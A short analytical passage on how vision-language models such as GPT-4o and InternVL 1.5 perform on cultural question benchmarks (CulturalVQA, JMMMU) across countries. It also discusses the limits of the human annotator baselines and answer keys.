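GPT-4o and InternVL 1.5 did equally well on the North American questions, so GPT-4o's whole advantage in this table comes from the African ones. Part of its remaining gap comes from the answer keys, because even local people in Nigeria and Rwanda scored only about 60%. Awal and colleagues also plotted scores by model release date and found a steep rise for non-Western countries from January 2024.

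The best evidence from later models is for Japan, where the top score on JMMMU's culture-specific items rose from 66.7% to 95.0% in about a year. But Japan has a large online population and a lot of published text, so progress there doesn't imply equal progress for Ethiopia or Rwanda. Open models have also improved less. Qwen3-VL-8B, from 2025, scored 55.8% on the same Japanese items, behind Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B, a smaller Japanese model that scored 61.5%. The large open models of 2025 still scored 8 to 13 points lower on questions about Korea than on other questions.

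Running a current model on CulturalVQA and comparing its scores with GPT-4o's country by country would give a more direct answer. The comparison would also need a new human baseline with more people per country. A model already within ten points of the Rwandan annotators has little room to improve before further gains only reflect a closer match to the answers of the particular annotators who wrote the key.
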